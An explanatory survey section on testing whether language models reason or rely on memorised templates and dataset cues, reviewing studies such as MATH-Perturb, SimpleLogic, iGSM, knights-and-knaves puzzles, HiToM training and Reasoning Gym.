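With only 117 questions, the score of a model that gets 95% right can move by about 4 points in either direction by chance. A modest drop could therefore have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as GPT-4o's original drop of 32 points.

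The two auditors also agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.32 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement may be because Claude Opus was more lenient, passing 36% of the sentences while GPT-5.5 passed 12%. If the kappa refers to the choice between keeping a question and discarding it, pass rates this different would limit it to about 0.4. The disagreement is less worrying because the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the questions that Claude Opus passed.

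A more serious problem is that language models did the auditing. A language model is likely to call a sentence ambiguous if it tempts language models to use it, so the audit may have removed the questions that would have exposed the weakness. One discarded sentence said that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which is distracting but gives little reason to change today's price. A model also wrote the sentences, and they may be easier to ignore than the originals.

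Human judges could settle this with fairly little effort by marking which sentences they would ignore. Until someone does that, the re-run gives good reason to doubt that the original drops measure a failure of reasoning. It doesn't show that models can ignore every irrelevant sentence that a person would.

### Changes that make the old method wrong

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem does not change the correct calculation, but some other changes do. *GSM-Plus*, a 2024 set of variations on GSM8K, includes both kinds. *GSM-SEM* (2026) points out that many of the changes in *GSM-Plus* alter the calculation and so require new answers.

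A small change to the toy problem shows why this is a more direct test for a learned template. Suppose Maria buys her tube of bouncy balls and now has 252 toys, not counting the stuffed animals. The answer becomes 252 − 47 − 63 = 142. A model that always subtracts the first three numbers from the fourth will still answer 120. The new question needs one subtraction fewer than the old one, so added difficulty can't explain the mistake, and the wrong answer itself suggests where it came from. (A careless reader could also answer 120, so it would help to compare the model with one that had never practised on the template.)

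In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made changes like this to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method solves the "simple" version but not the "hard" one. Both versions had to stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer. The hard versions were similar enough to the originals that a standard measure of textual similarity nearly always matched each one to its source.

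| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

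Most models did about as well on the simple versions as on the originals, or a few points worse. All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, including o1-mini, which scored 16 points lower on them than on the simple ones.

Unlike the other models, MetaMath-13B lost most of its points on the simple versions. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the MATH training set. MetaMath solved 32% of these in their original form but only 7% of their simple versions. On the problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions. The drop from 32% to 7% looks like a large instance gap on problems the model had trained on.

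The nine commercial models show no such pattern on the hard versions. From the original to the hard versions, their scores fell by an average of 19 points on problems from the training part and 21 points on problems from the test part. Their difficulty with a hard version evidently doesn't come from having practised on that particular problem. They might be misapplying methods learned from many similar problems, or the hard versions might simply be more difficult to solve.

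The modified problems are harder by design. The students raised the degree of polynomials, made numbers too large to try every case, and removed symmetries that had simplified the original. Huang and colleagues say that the lower scores indicate greater difficulty, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the changes make the problems more complex. The scores therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from learned methods, and finding out requires looking at the mistakes.

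### Signs of the old method

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of three consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a specific order, and the first must have been sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the probability is 1/36.

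Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three must be sitting together, but then confused the new condition with the original one and gave the original answer of 1/12. However, it was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attribute only 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

In another example, the original problem is to find all whole numbers n that satisfy ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The hard version changes the divisors from 4 and 2 to 9 and 3 and requires only the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 are solutions but gave both as its answer. Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation of the original problem's requirement to find all solutions. That is possible, but the model solved the new equation correctly, and equation problems usually do require every solution.

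They read 20 wrong answers from each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. These are rough estimates. With 8 cases out of 20, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, even if every case was judged correctly.

Still, they allow a rough calculation. On 56 problems, o1-mini solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. If memorisation caused 40% of these failures, it accounts for about 22 of the 279 problems, or 8 points, which is half of the model's 16-point drop. The same calculation for Claude gives 10 points out of 20.

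A stricter count includes only wrong answers that match the original problem's answer. This count misses cases where the model used the old method with new numbers, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's reasoning. Nine of o1-mini's 60 errors on the hard versions matched the original answer, which accounts for only 3 points of accuracy, and none of its 14 errors on the simple versions did. For most of the models, fewer than 10% of errors matched the original answer.

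Huang and colleagues also tried showing each model the original problem and its solution before the new one. This usually helped on the simple versions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58% to 83%. On the hard versions, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved, so its score didn't change. They attribute the new failures to the example misleading the model.

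Some of those changes must be due to chance, though. Without an example, Claude solved the round-table problem on only half its attempts, and a model that inconsistent will solve a somewhat different set of problems each time it takes the same test. The net effect on each model's score is more informative. When shown the original solution, 12 of the 18 models did better on the hard versions, three did worse and three stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also compared the original with a randomly chosen problem from the same subject, and the original helped more for 14 of the 15 models they tested this way. The old solution may mislead a model on some problems, but it seems to help overall.

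### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar answers

A tester can control for difficulty by changing a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong but the new one is no harder to find. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant should switch to the remaining door, because the first choice is right only a third of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant in which the contestant should not switch, but several models still gave the classic answer of switching.

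The same study disguised other famous probability puzzles without changing their mathematics. Models had solved nearly all the originals, with Simpson's paradox as the main exception, but on the disguised versions their accuracy fell by over 20% on average. Models may fail on these by not using a familiar method that still works, whereas in the Monty Hall variant they use one that doesn't. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) changed olympiad problems in several ways at once, including rewording them, changing values and adding distractors. Combining changes is a sensible way to prevent recall, but it makes it hard to tell which change caused a failure.

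*BrainBench* (2026) uses everyday questions that need no mathematics. For example, walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but not if you are taking your car to be washed. Models averaged 40% on questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint like this one. They presumably know that a car wash requires a car, so the paper attributes the failure to models giving the answer that would be right for most similar-sounding questions.

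Models pick up these habits from ordinary text, not from a task generator, and people also fall for trick questions. Generated tests can measure such habits more systematically. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and gives the model examples from which to infer the new ones. On most problems, ordinary arithmetic then produces a known wrong answer, so researchers can count how often a model gives that answer. Even the strongest models tested gave it more often than chance would explain. However, some of these errors may reflect difficulty rather than habit, because a model that couldn't work out the new rule might reasonably fall back on the old one.

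More recent models have the same weakness, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. None used a thinking mode, which might help a model notice what has changed by letting it work through the problem at length before answering.

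Extra reasoning doesn't always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length sometimes override an unusual condition and return to a familiar line of reasoning, even though they can follow the instruction. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on the outputs of other models, some of which reason straight to an answer while others check and backtrack. Whether the trained models checked and backtracked depended on irrelevant features of the wording instead of the structure of the problem. They tended to check too little on questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, not the familiar 9.

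## Cues that a generator leaves in its tasks

A generator can also accidentally teach a model to rely on features unrelated to the skill. Its author decides how many facts and rules to put in a problem and which question to ask, and these choices can make the answer partly predictable from such features. In CoinRun, the coin's fixed position was a cue that held in every level. Most cues only make some answers more likely, so they are harder to notice.

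### Guessing from the number of rules

Suppose a generator produces small logic problems. Each one contains the fact that Alice is tall and some rules, such as "If Alice is tall, Alice is kind". The generator draws the second adjective in each rule at random from a list of ten, with repeats allowed. The question is whether Alice has a quality picked at random from the same list. The answer is true if some rule leads to that quality and false otherwise.

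Each rule has a 1 in 10 chance of naming the adjective in the question, so a problem with r rules is true with probability 1 − 0.9^r. Suppose the generator uses 2, 6, 10 and 14 rules equally often.

| Rules | Answer is true | Best guess | Guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | false | 81% |
| 6 | 47% | false | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | true | 65% |
| 14 | 77% | true | 77% |

Someone who counts the rules without reading them will be right 69% of the time on average. Always answering "true" would get 52%.

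Suppose a second author uses the same sentences but finds the false problems too bare and pads them with rules that don't affect the answer. Now 70% of false problems have 10 or 14 rules, and 70% of true ones have 2 or 6. The same guess, based on the number of rules, is now right only 30% of the time. A model that applies the rules scores 100% on both versions.

The first author could remove the cue by discarding problems. Only 19% of the two-rule problems are true, so an even split means keeping all of these and an equal number of false ones, or 38% of the two-rule problems. To keep the four rule counts equally common, the author has to cut the other groups to the same size, and so must generate about 2.6 times as many problems to end up with the original number. In general, if one answer is correct with probability p > 1/2 among problems with a given feature, balancing that feature takes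 at least 1/[2(1 − p)] times as many problems.

It takes less work to change how the generator picks the question. For each set of rules, it could choose an adjective that follows from them half the time and one that doesn't the other half. (It would have to redraw the rare sets from which all ten adjectives follow.) Both answers are then equally likely for any set of rules, so the rules alone don't help anyone guess the answer.

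### BERT and SimpleLogic

The cleanest experiment on such cues dates from 2022 and uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained it on a family of logic problems called SimpleLogic. (This is a different team from the one that wrote GSM1k.)

A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and that Alice is tall. One rule says that if Alice is kind and tall, she is brave, and another that if she is brave, she is calm. If the query is whether Alice is calm, the answer is true, and the proof takes two steps. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, whose meanings don't matter. It has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions, and the problem takes zero to six steps. Anything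 that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false. Every problem can be solved by a simple procedure called forward chaining, which applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds its conclusion to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers for these problems. The rule-priority sampler draws facts, rules and a query at random, then computes the answer by forward chaining. The label-priority sampler first sets which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both use the same sentences, and according to the paper, either can produce any problem in SimpleLogic.

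They generated 560,000 problems with each sampler, split equally among depths of zero to six steps, and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
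| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |

Each model did almost perfectly on problems from the sampler it was trained on and much worse on problems from the other. Training on both samplers gave high accuracy on both, but altering the label-priority sampler to allow more alternative proofs reduced accuracy on six-step problems to 55.2%.

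Difficulty doesn't easily explain this, because one BERT scored 57.3% on the six-step label-priority problems and the other scored 99.0% on the same problems. But the second model may have relied on cues of its own, so its score doesn't prove that the problems are easy to solve by reasoning.

A stronger reply is that BERT has enough capacity for the correct procedure. Zhang and colleagues proved that a version with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem of up to n − 2 steps, and they proved it by writing down suitable parameters. The first layer turns each rule into three conditions and a conclusion, each with a code for its adjective and a truth value. (Rules with fewer conditions get dummy ones that are always true.) In each later layer, every condition looks for places where its adjective appears as a conclusion and copies the truth value from there. The copying is slightly imprecise,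 so a true condition ends up between 0.8 and 1 and a false one between 0 and 0.2. The layer adds the three values to get s and sets the conclusion to

10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are true, their sum s is at least 2.4 and the conclusion is 1. If any condition is false, s is at most 2.2 and the conclusion is 0. Each layer therefore performs one step of forward chaining. The team programmed this model with BERT's usual 12 layers, and it solved every problem of up to ten steps. The proof shows that the right parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

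### What BERT used instead

The answer was true for 49.9% of the rule-priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues explain that this follows from logic, since adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable. Problems with more rules therefore have true answers more often, unless the sampler corrects for this.

To test whether BERT used this cue, they built a balanced rule-priority set in which half the problems at each rule count up to 80 were true. The next table gives accuracy on six-step problems.

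| Trained on | Rule-priority | Balanced rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model lost 7 points when the rule count stopped being informative. The model trained on balanced problems also did 2.6 points worse on those problems, so they are probably a little harder. Reliance on the rule count would then account for about 5 of the 7 points, and Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that nothing else can explain the drop.

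Balancing also improved accuracy on the other sampler by 11 points, to 68.1%, which is still a poor score on a true-or-false test. Most of the failure must have other causes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that there are countless other cues. One is the average number of adjectives on the left-hand side of a rule (counting each fact as a rule with one adjective there). This number is a cue because a rule with more conditions is less likely to apply.

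They also argue that removing all these cues together is infeasible. Of the rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. The share rises to 97.5% when the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75, and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula above, balancing these groups requires generating at least 5, 20 and 55 times as many problems as are kept. Even balancing for rule count alone, and only up to 80 rules, took 5.6 million problems to get 560,000.

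This is a good argument against discarding problems, but there are other ways to remove cues. *To See the Unseen* (2026) uses a sampler similar to rule-priority that picks a true query half the time. As in the toy example, this should make the number of facts, the number of rules and their length uninformative all at once, with almost no extra work. Some cues would remain, such as how often the query appears in the rules, and selecting problems by depth afterwards could bring the others back.

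Another method is to pair each problem with a near-copy that has the opposite answer, which Vompa and Tammet (2026) did in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* by adding or removing a few rules or facts. In their rule-priority data, pairing cut the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.277 to 0.019, and its correlation with the number of times the query appears from 0.431 to 0.078. They then trained small models on rule-priority problems and tested them on label-priority ones. Pairing improved accuracy by 7 to 9 points on average when the model also practised writing out its steps. Without that practice, it gave no clear improvement on problems as short as those in training. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that a model could still exploit more complicated cues.

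The designer of a task generator only needs to remove the predictive features that are easier to learn than the intended skill. Removing every feature that predicts the answer is impossible, and also undesirable, because the result of forward chaining is one of those features.

### Later language models

BERT answers in a single pass, while current language models can write out their reasoning first. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) tested whether this helps by training BART, another fairly small pre-trained model, to write a whole proof and then an answer. The model still did worse on problems from the sampler it wasn't trained on, even though a proof has to mention particular rules. The version trained on label-priority problems got 93.9% of those right and 80.6% of the rule-priority ones.

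They also trained BART to choose only the next rule. A separate program applied the rule, updated the facts and gave BART the new problem. This system scored above 99.8% on every combination of samplers. The usual cue, the number of rules, doesn't help a model choose which rule to apply. BART also no longer had to keep track of what it had proved, because the program did that.

Testers can't control what larger models have practised on, but they can use problems where guessing is unlikely to work. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard logic task called 3-SAT and also presents it as ordering food for a group. Each person names three wishes, such as nachos, ratatouille or no pie, and the model has to find an order that grants everyone at least one. With random wishes, the task is hardest when there are about 4.27 people for every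 dish. Nearly any group can be satisfied when there are fewer people per dish, and almost none can when there are many more.

In the hard region, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 dropped to about 10%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better there than the others did on easy problems. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the other models depend on statistical cues, which are scarce in the hard region. But these problems also take the most searching to solve, so a model that reasons correctly but gives up early would show the same pattern.

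The same researchers also tested Horn-SAT, which uses the same kind of clauses as SimpleLogic, and R1 was nearly perfect. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *JustLogic*, found that several reasoning models scored above the human average on generated logic problems, though only R1's lead was statistically significant. The models without extended reasoning scored below that average. BERT's failure is therefore weak evidence of what a recent reasoning model can do with problems of this size, but it is still a good example of a model doing well on one sampler's problems without learning the skill.

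### A model that solved longer problems

Other experiments with generated data have had much more encouraging results. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with GPT-2's design from scratch, using only maths problems from a generator called iGSM.

Each sentence in an iGSM problem defines one quantity, such as the number of backpacks in each film studio at a school, in terms of others. The generator draws a graph of which quantities depend on which, then describes it in sentences in random order and asks for one of the quantities. Some of the others are irrelevant to the answer. To keep the calculations easy, arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 equals 7. The training solutions compute only the quantities needed for the answer, one at a time.

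Ye and colleagues were unusually careful to keep training templates out of the test. They reduced each solution to its structure, ignoring names and numbers, and used different structures for training and testing. They estimate that the 21-step problems alone have at least 90 trillion structures, far too many for a model with about 100 million parameters to store. The model solved about 99% of the new problems, so its accuracy on familiar templates can be only slightly higher.

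Training stopped at 21 steps, but Ye and colleagues also tested longer problems. The table shows results for models of different depths.

| Model | 21 steps | 28 steps | 30 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 71.7% | 46.3% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| 12 layers | 99.5% | 96.0% | 91.0% | 84.3% |
| 20 layers | 99.8% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 87.4% |

The 4-layer model has about twice as many parameters as either of the others, so depth clearly matters more here than size.

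The researchers then used probes to examine the 12-layer model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the problem from a network's internal state while the network's parameters stay fixed. Here the probe could also make a small adjustment to how the network reads its input. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether a given quantity was needed for the answer with 99.6% accuracy on 21-step problems and 95.5% on 32-step ones.

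Another probe predicted whether one quantity depended on another, directly or through other quantities. It was about 99% accurate on both the "yes" and "no" cases, while always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time. The probe worked even for quantities that the solution never used.

Reading a fact from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, and a probe can learn to compute some things itself. Ye and colleagues checked for the latter by probing an untrained network, from which the probes read much less. There is also some evidence that the trained model uses what the probes read. On problems where the team had changed the question, the model sometimes computed a quantity it didn't need. On the harder problems, the probe had wrongly marked about four in five of these quantities as necessary before the model began to write, so errors in the written solution evidently tend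 to accompany errors in the internal plan.

### Memorising puzzles and learning from them

A model can memorise its practice problems and get better at new ones in the same training run. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are both knights. If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement that he is a knave would be true. So Ben is a knave, and Ann, who said so, is a knight.

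Their generator makes puzzles for two to eight people. It can also alter a puzzle slightly, for example by replacing one statement so that the solution changes. They measure memorisation with this score:

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those after a small change, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Unreliability can look like memorisation on this score, as it can on Srivastava and colleagues' reasoning gap. A model with a random 50% chance of solving each puzzle would score 0.25.

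Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. In one condition, the puzzles came with only their answers. GPT-4o-mini came close to solving all its training puzzles, but the memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles. As Llama3-8B trained, its memorisation score rose, while it failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved when they were changed.

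A model's memorisation score can rise even as it solves more puzzles both before and after a change, because the score is the share of training puzzles it solves multiplied by the fraction of those it fails once they are changed. Suppose a model first solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those after a change. Its score is 0.18, and it solves 2% of the puzzles in both forms. If it later solves all the training puzzles and fails half of them after a change, its score rises to 0.5 and the share it solves in both forms rises to 50%.

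Performance on new puzzles improved too, and training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, compared with almost none before. Each has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain this. Llama3-8B improved somewhat when every training answer was partly wrong, perhaps because it learned from the roles that were still right. GPT-4o-mini didn't, but it did improve when at most half the training answers were wrong.

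When the researchers swapped the two names, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the trained models' accuracy on the training puzzles fell nearly to zero. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. An answer recalled from training would also be wrong about every person after the swap. Since the definition was the same in every training puzzle, training did not require the models to use it, just as it did not require the CoinRun agents to look for the coin.

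### Why the results differ

The most important difference is that Zhang and colleagues also tested BERT on data from a sampler it wasn't trained on, while iGSM and the knights-and-knaves study each used a single generator throughout. If Zhang and colleagues had tested only on the training sampler, they would have seen scores of 95.5% or more and might well have concluded that BERT could reason. A 32-step iGSM problem is harder than anything in training, and solving it is good evidence that the model learned a procedure that extends to longer problems. But the same program chose which quantities depend on which and wrote the same kinds of sentences, so a regularity that holds at 21 steps will probably hold at 32. Testing on longer problems or on puzzles with more people therefore doesn't measure the generator gap if they come from the same generator as the training data.

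Word problems written by a teacher would be an unfair test of the iGSM model because it has never seen ordinary English. A second author could write a fairer test by keeping iGSM's wording and sampling the dependency graphs differently, and the model might well pass it. The label-priority sampler made this kind of change for SimpleLogic.

There are reasons to expect the model trained on iGSM to do better than BERT. Weak cues are valuable when the answer is true or false, and even the toy rule count raises the accuracy of a guess from 52% to 69%. An iGSM answer is one of 23 numbers, and Ye and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. The training solutions also show the model which quantity to compute next, which is hard to predict from the number of sentences. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) argues that models rely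 on shortcuts when they do multi-step arithmetic without written steps. But written steps don't fully prevent this, as BART's whole proofs showed.

The choice of sampler alone can also determine whether a model learns a task. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small models to find the next step on a path through a graph, which is equivalent to finding the next step in a simple proof. One sampler connected the graphs at random, so long searches were very rare. Another made searches of every length equally common and made shortcuts useless. The model trained on random graphs often failed when it had to look five steps ahead, even though its training data included such problems. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on graphs from all three samplers in the study, including the two that were not used to train it.

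This is a direct test across samplers, and the model passed it. But when training stopped at searches of 12 steps, the model could solve searches of 13 and 14 steps and nothing longer, and larger graphs were harder to learn even for larger models. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also found that adding simple examples to the training data improved accuracy on complex ones.

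The amount of data may also explain some of the difference. The graph models were trained on 883 million examples, while BERT's dataset had 560,000 problems, including those set aside for testing, and BERT was trained on its portion 20 times over. Cues almost never fully determine the answer, so a model that relies on them will keep making some mistakes, and further training could in principle correct these by moving the model towards the right procedure. Training BERT on several hundred million rule-priority problems, then testing it on label-priority ones, would show whether more data from a flawed sampler is enough for it to learn that procedure.

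## Training language models on generated tasks

Developers train language models on generated tasks even though people will use the models for other tasks. BERT's failure on problems from a second SimpleLogic sampler raises the question of whether such training carries over. These models can already read and calculate, so the generated tasks serve as additional training, usually through RLVR. Researchers can measure the benefit by testing a model before and after this training, both on the generator's own tasks and on problems from an independent source.

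### Practice on stories about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Many tests of it use a story in which someone misses an event. For example, Sally puts her ball in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. "Where does Sally think the ball is?" is a first-order question. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" is a second-order question, and higher orders are possible.

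*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of such questions. HiToM builds its stories from templates in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM uses conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult for language models. Training made ten passes over 900 questions from each dataset. The independent test was OpenToM, a set of longer stories written by a language model.

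Training a model only on HiToM raised its accuracy on HiToM from 44.4% to 82.9%. Its accuracy on OpenToM went from 59.2% to 59.9%, a difference well within chance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the lack of improvement on OpenToM, because before training the model was more accurate on OpenToM than on HiToM. Both datasets also include second-order questions. Accuracy on these rose from 48.3% to 77.5% in HiToM, but fell from 44% to 42% on the OpenToM ones about where an object is.

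Training on FANToM had a similar effect. The model's accuracy on two-choice questions about false beliefs rose from 27% to 91.5%. Its starting score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of this gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. But when Sarangi and Salam asked it to list the characters who knew a certain fact in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, slightly below the 43% it scored before this training.

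They also trained the model on HiToM questions of particular orders. The table gives some of the results.

| Trained on | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| 1st order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| 4th order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| 1st and 2nd | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

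The untrained model generally did worse on longer chains. After training on the first three orders, it did better as the chains got longer, and best on fourth-order questions, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think it very unlikely that the model had suddenly mastered complex recursive thought. They suggest that it exploited some artefact of the templates that predicts the answer better in higher-order questions, but they don't identify it.

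A generator with such an artefact is easy to invent. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve are in a room with a ball. Ann puts it in a box and leaves, Ben moves it to a bag and leaves, and then Cara, Dan and Eve do the same in turn with a drawer, a basket and a jar. Ann thinks the ball is in the box and, since she knows of no later move, thinks that Ben thinks so too. Ben knows that Ann thinks it is in the box. The answer is "the box" whenever Ann appears anywhere in the question. A first-order question names one of the five people, and a fourth-order question names four. If the generator picks different people at random, someone who always answers "the box" will be right on 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order questions.

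The full rule for these stories, which is only slightly longer, is to find the person in the question who left first and say where that person last saw the ball. This reasoning is correct, and a longer chain adds very little work. A rising score could therefore also come from a model that had learned the right rule but applied it imperfectly.

A model that had learned the right rule should still do well on first-order questions, though. The model trained only on fourth-order questions lost 31 points on first-order ones, and its scores rise with the order much as the shortcut's do. This supports Sarangi and Salam's explanation, at least for that model. The evidence is less clear for the model trained on the first three orders, because it improved at every order. Someone could settle the matter by generating HiToM stories in which every answer is equally likely at every order, much as Zhang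 and colleagues balanced the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

The paper's title is a claim about small language models in general, but the experiment used one model and 900 questions per dataset. A larger model might have learned more from the same stories. More varied training data might also have helped, although training on all three datasets together left OpenToM accuracy at 59.4%.

### A method that the model stopped using

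A model can also learn a sound method on generated tasks and then fail to use it when the tasks change. Pang and Wang (2026) found this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, using problems about functions that turn one string of digits into another. The prompt gives a function's code and an output, and the model has to find several inputs that produce that output.

For example, a function might replace each digit with its remainder after division by 5. Given the output 3142, the model could answer with the inputs 3142 and 8697. It can derive these one digit at a time, since only 3 and 8 leave a remainder of 3. It can also guess whole strings and check them, but only one four-digit string in 625 works. For a ten-digit output, about one ten-digit string in 10 million works.

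Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50,000 problems that used 18 such functions. The outputs had four to six digits, and each problem asked for two inputs. On similar problems with six unseen functions, the model got about 90% right. A language model classified 85% of the solutions as deriving the answer instead of just guessing strings.

The team then changed the problems in four ways. When they asked for three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. It fell as they made larger changes, and was only 6% on functions whose outputs differ in length from their inputs. On the three harder sets of problems, the model derived the answer less than half the time. In most of its failures, it kept trying one string after another until it ran out of space.

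The model clearly could use the better method, and it had not exploited a faulty checker. Training may have done little to discourage guessing as a fallback, because guessing sometimes succeeds on short strings and the reward depends only on the answer. A developer who tested the model only on unseen functions of the usual kind would have seen a score of 90% and no sign of this problem.

Changing the mixture of training tasks greatly reduced the collapse, so harder problems don't fully explain it. Pang and Wang replaced half the training problems with ones whose functions have exactly one input for each output. Accuracy on the usual problems hardly changed, but the model derived its answers almost twice as often on the altered problems and solved many more of them. The replacement problems look less like the final test, where the answer consists of several inputs. Pang and Wang argue that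 these problems helped because a derivation is more certain when each digit has only one possible source. The new mixture also included a wider range of functions, which may have contributed.

### Libraries of generators

If a model trained on a single source learns habits that work only on that source, a natural remedy is to train it on many. Stojanovski and colleagues tested this with the Reasoning Gym library, whose generators fall into categories such as algebra, logic and games. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on some tasks in a category and tested it on another task from that category.

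The model's accuracy rose in all five categories tested, by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic tasks, 6.3 in arithmetic, 2.0 in cognition and 3.3 in games. However, each test had only 50 problems, which the team ran three times, so the gain in games, from zero to 3.3%, amounts to about five right answers in 150 attempts. Stojanovski and colleagues take that gain as a sign that training can create entirely new reasoning abilities, but five right answers are weak evidence for this.

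The paper graphs the reward during training but doesn't give accuracy on the training tasks. The reward rose steeply at first, partly because it included a bonus for putting the answer in the required format.

The next experiment tested models on task categories they hadn't been trained on. Thirteen of the 16 results were improvements, and the average gain was 9.7 points. Training on algorithmic tasks raised algebra scores from 24% to 53% and geometry scores from under 1% to 23%. The three declines were small, including drops of about 2 points on ARC puzzles after training on algebra or games.

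Some of these gains look too large to come from new skill in the subject. Before this training, the model could solve nearly half the problems in the MATH competition benchmark, so it presumably knew more geometry than its score of 0.83% reflected. It may often have given its answers in a form that the checker couldn't read, and practice in any category may have taught it the right form.

Outside benchmarks are a better test because the library's developers had no part in writing them. After 600 steps of training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, the same Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2% after 800 steps. Both gained half a point on GSM8K. Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would explain.

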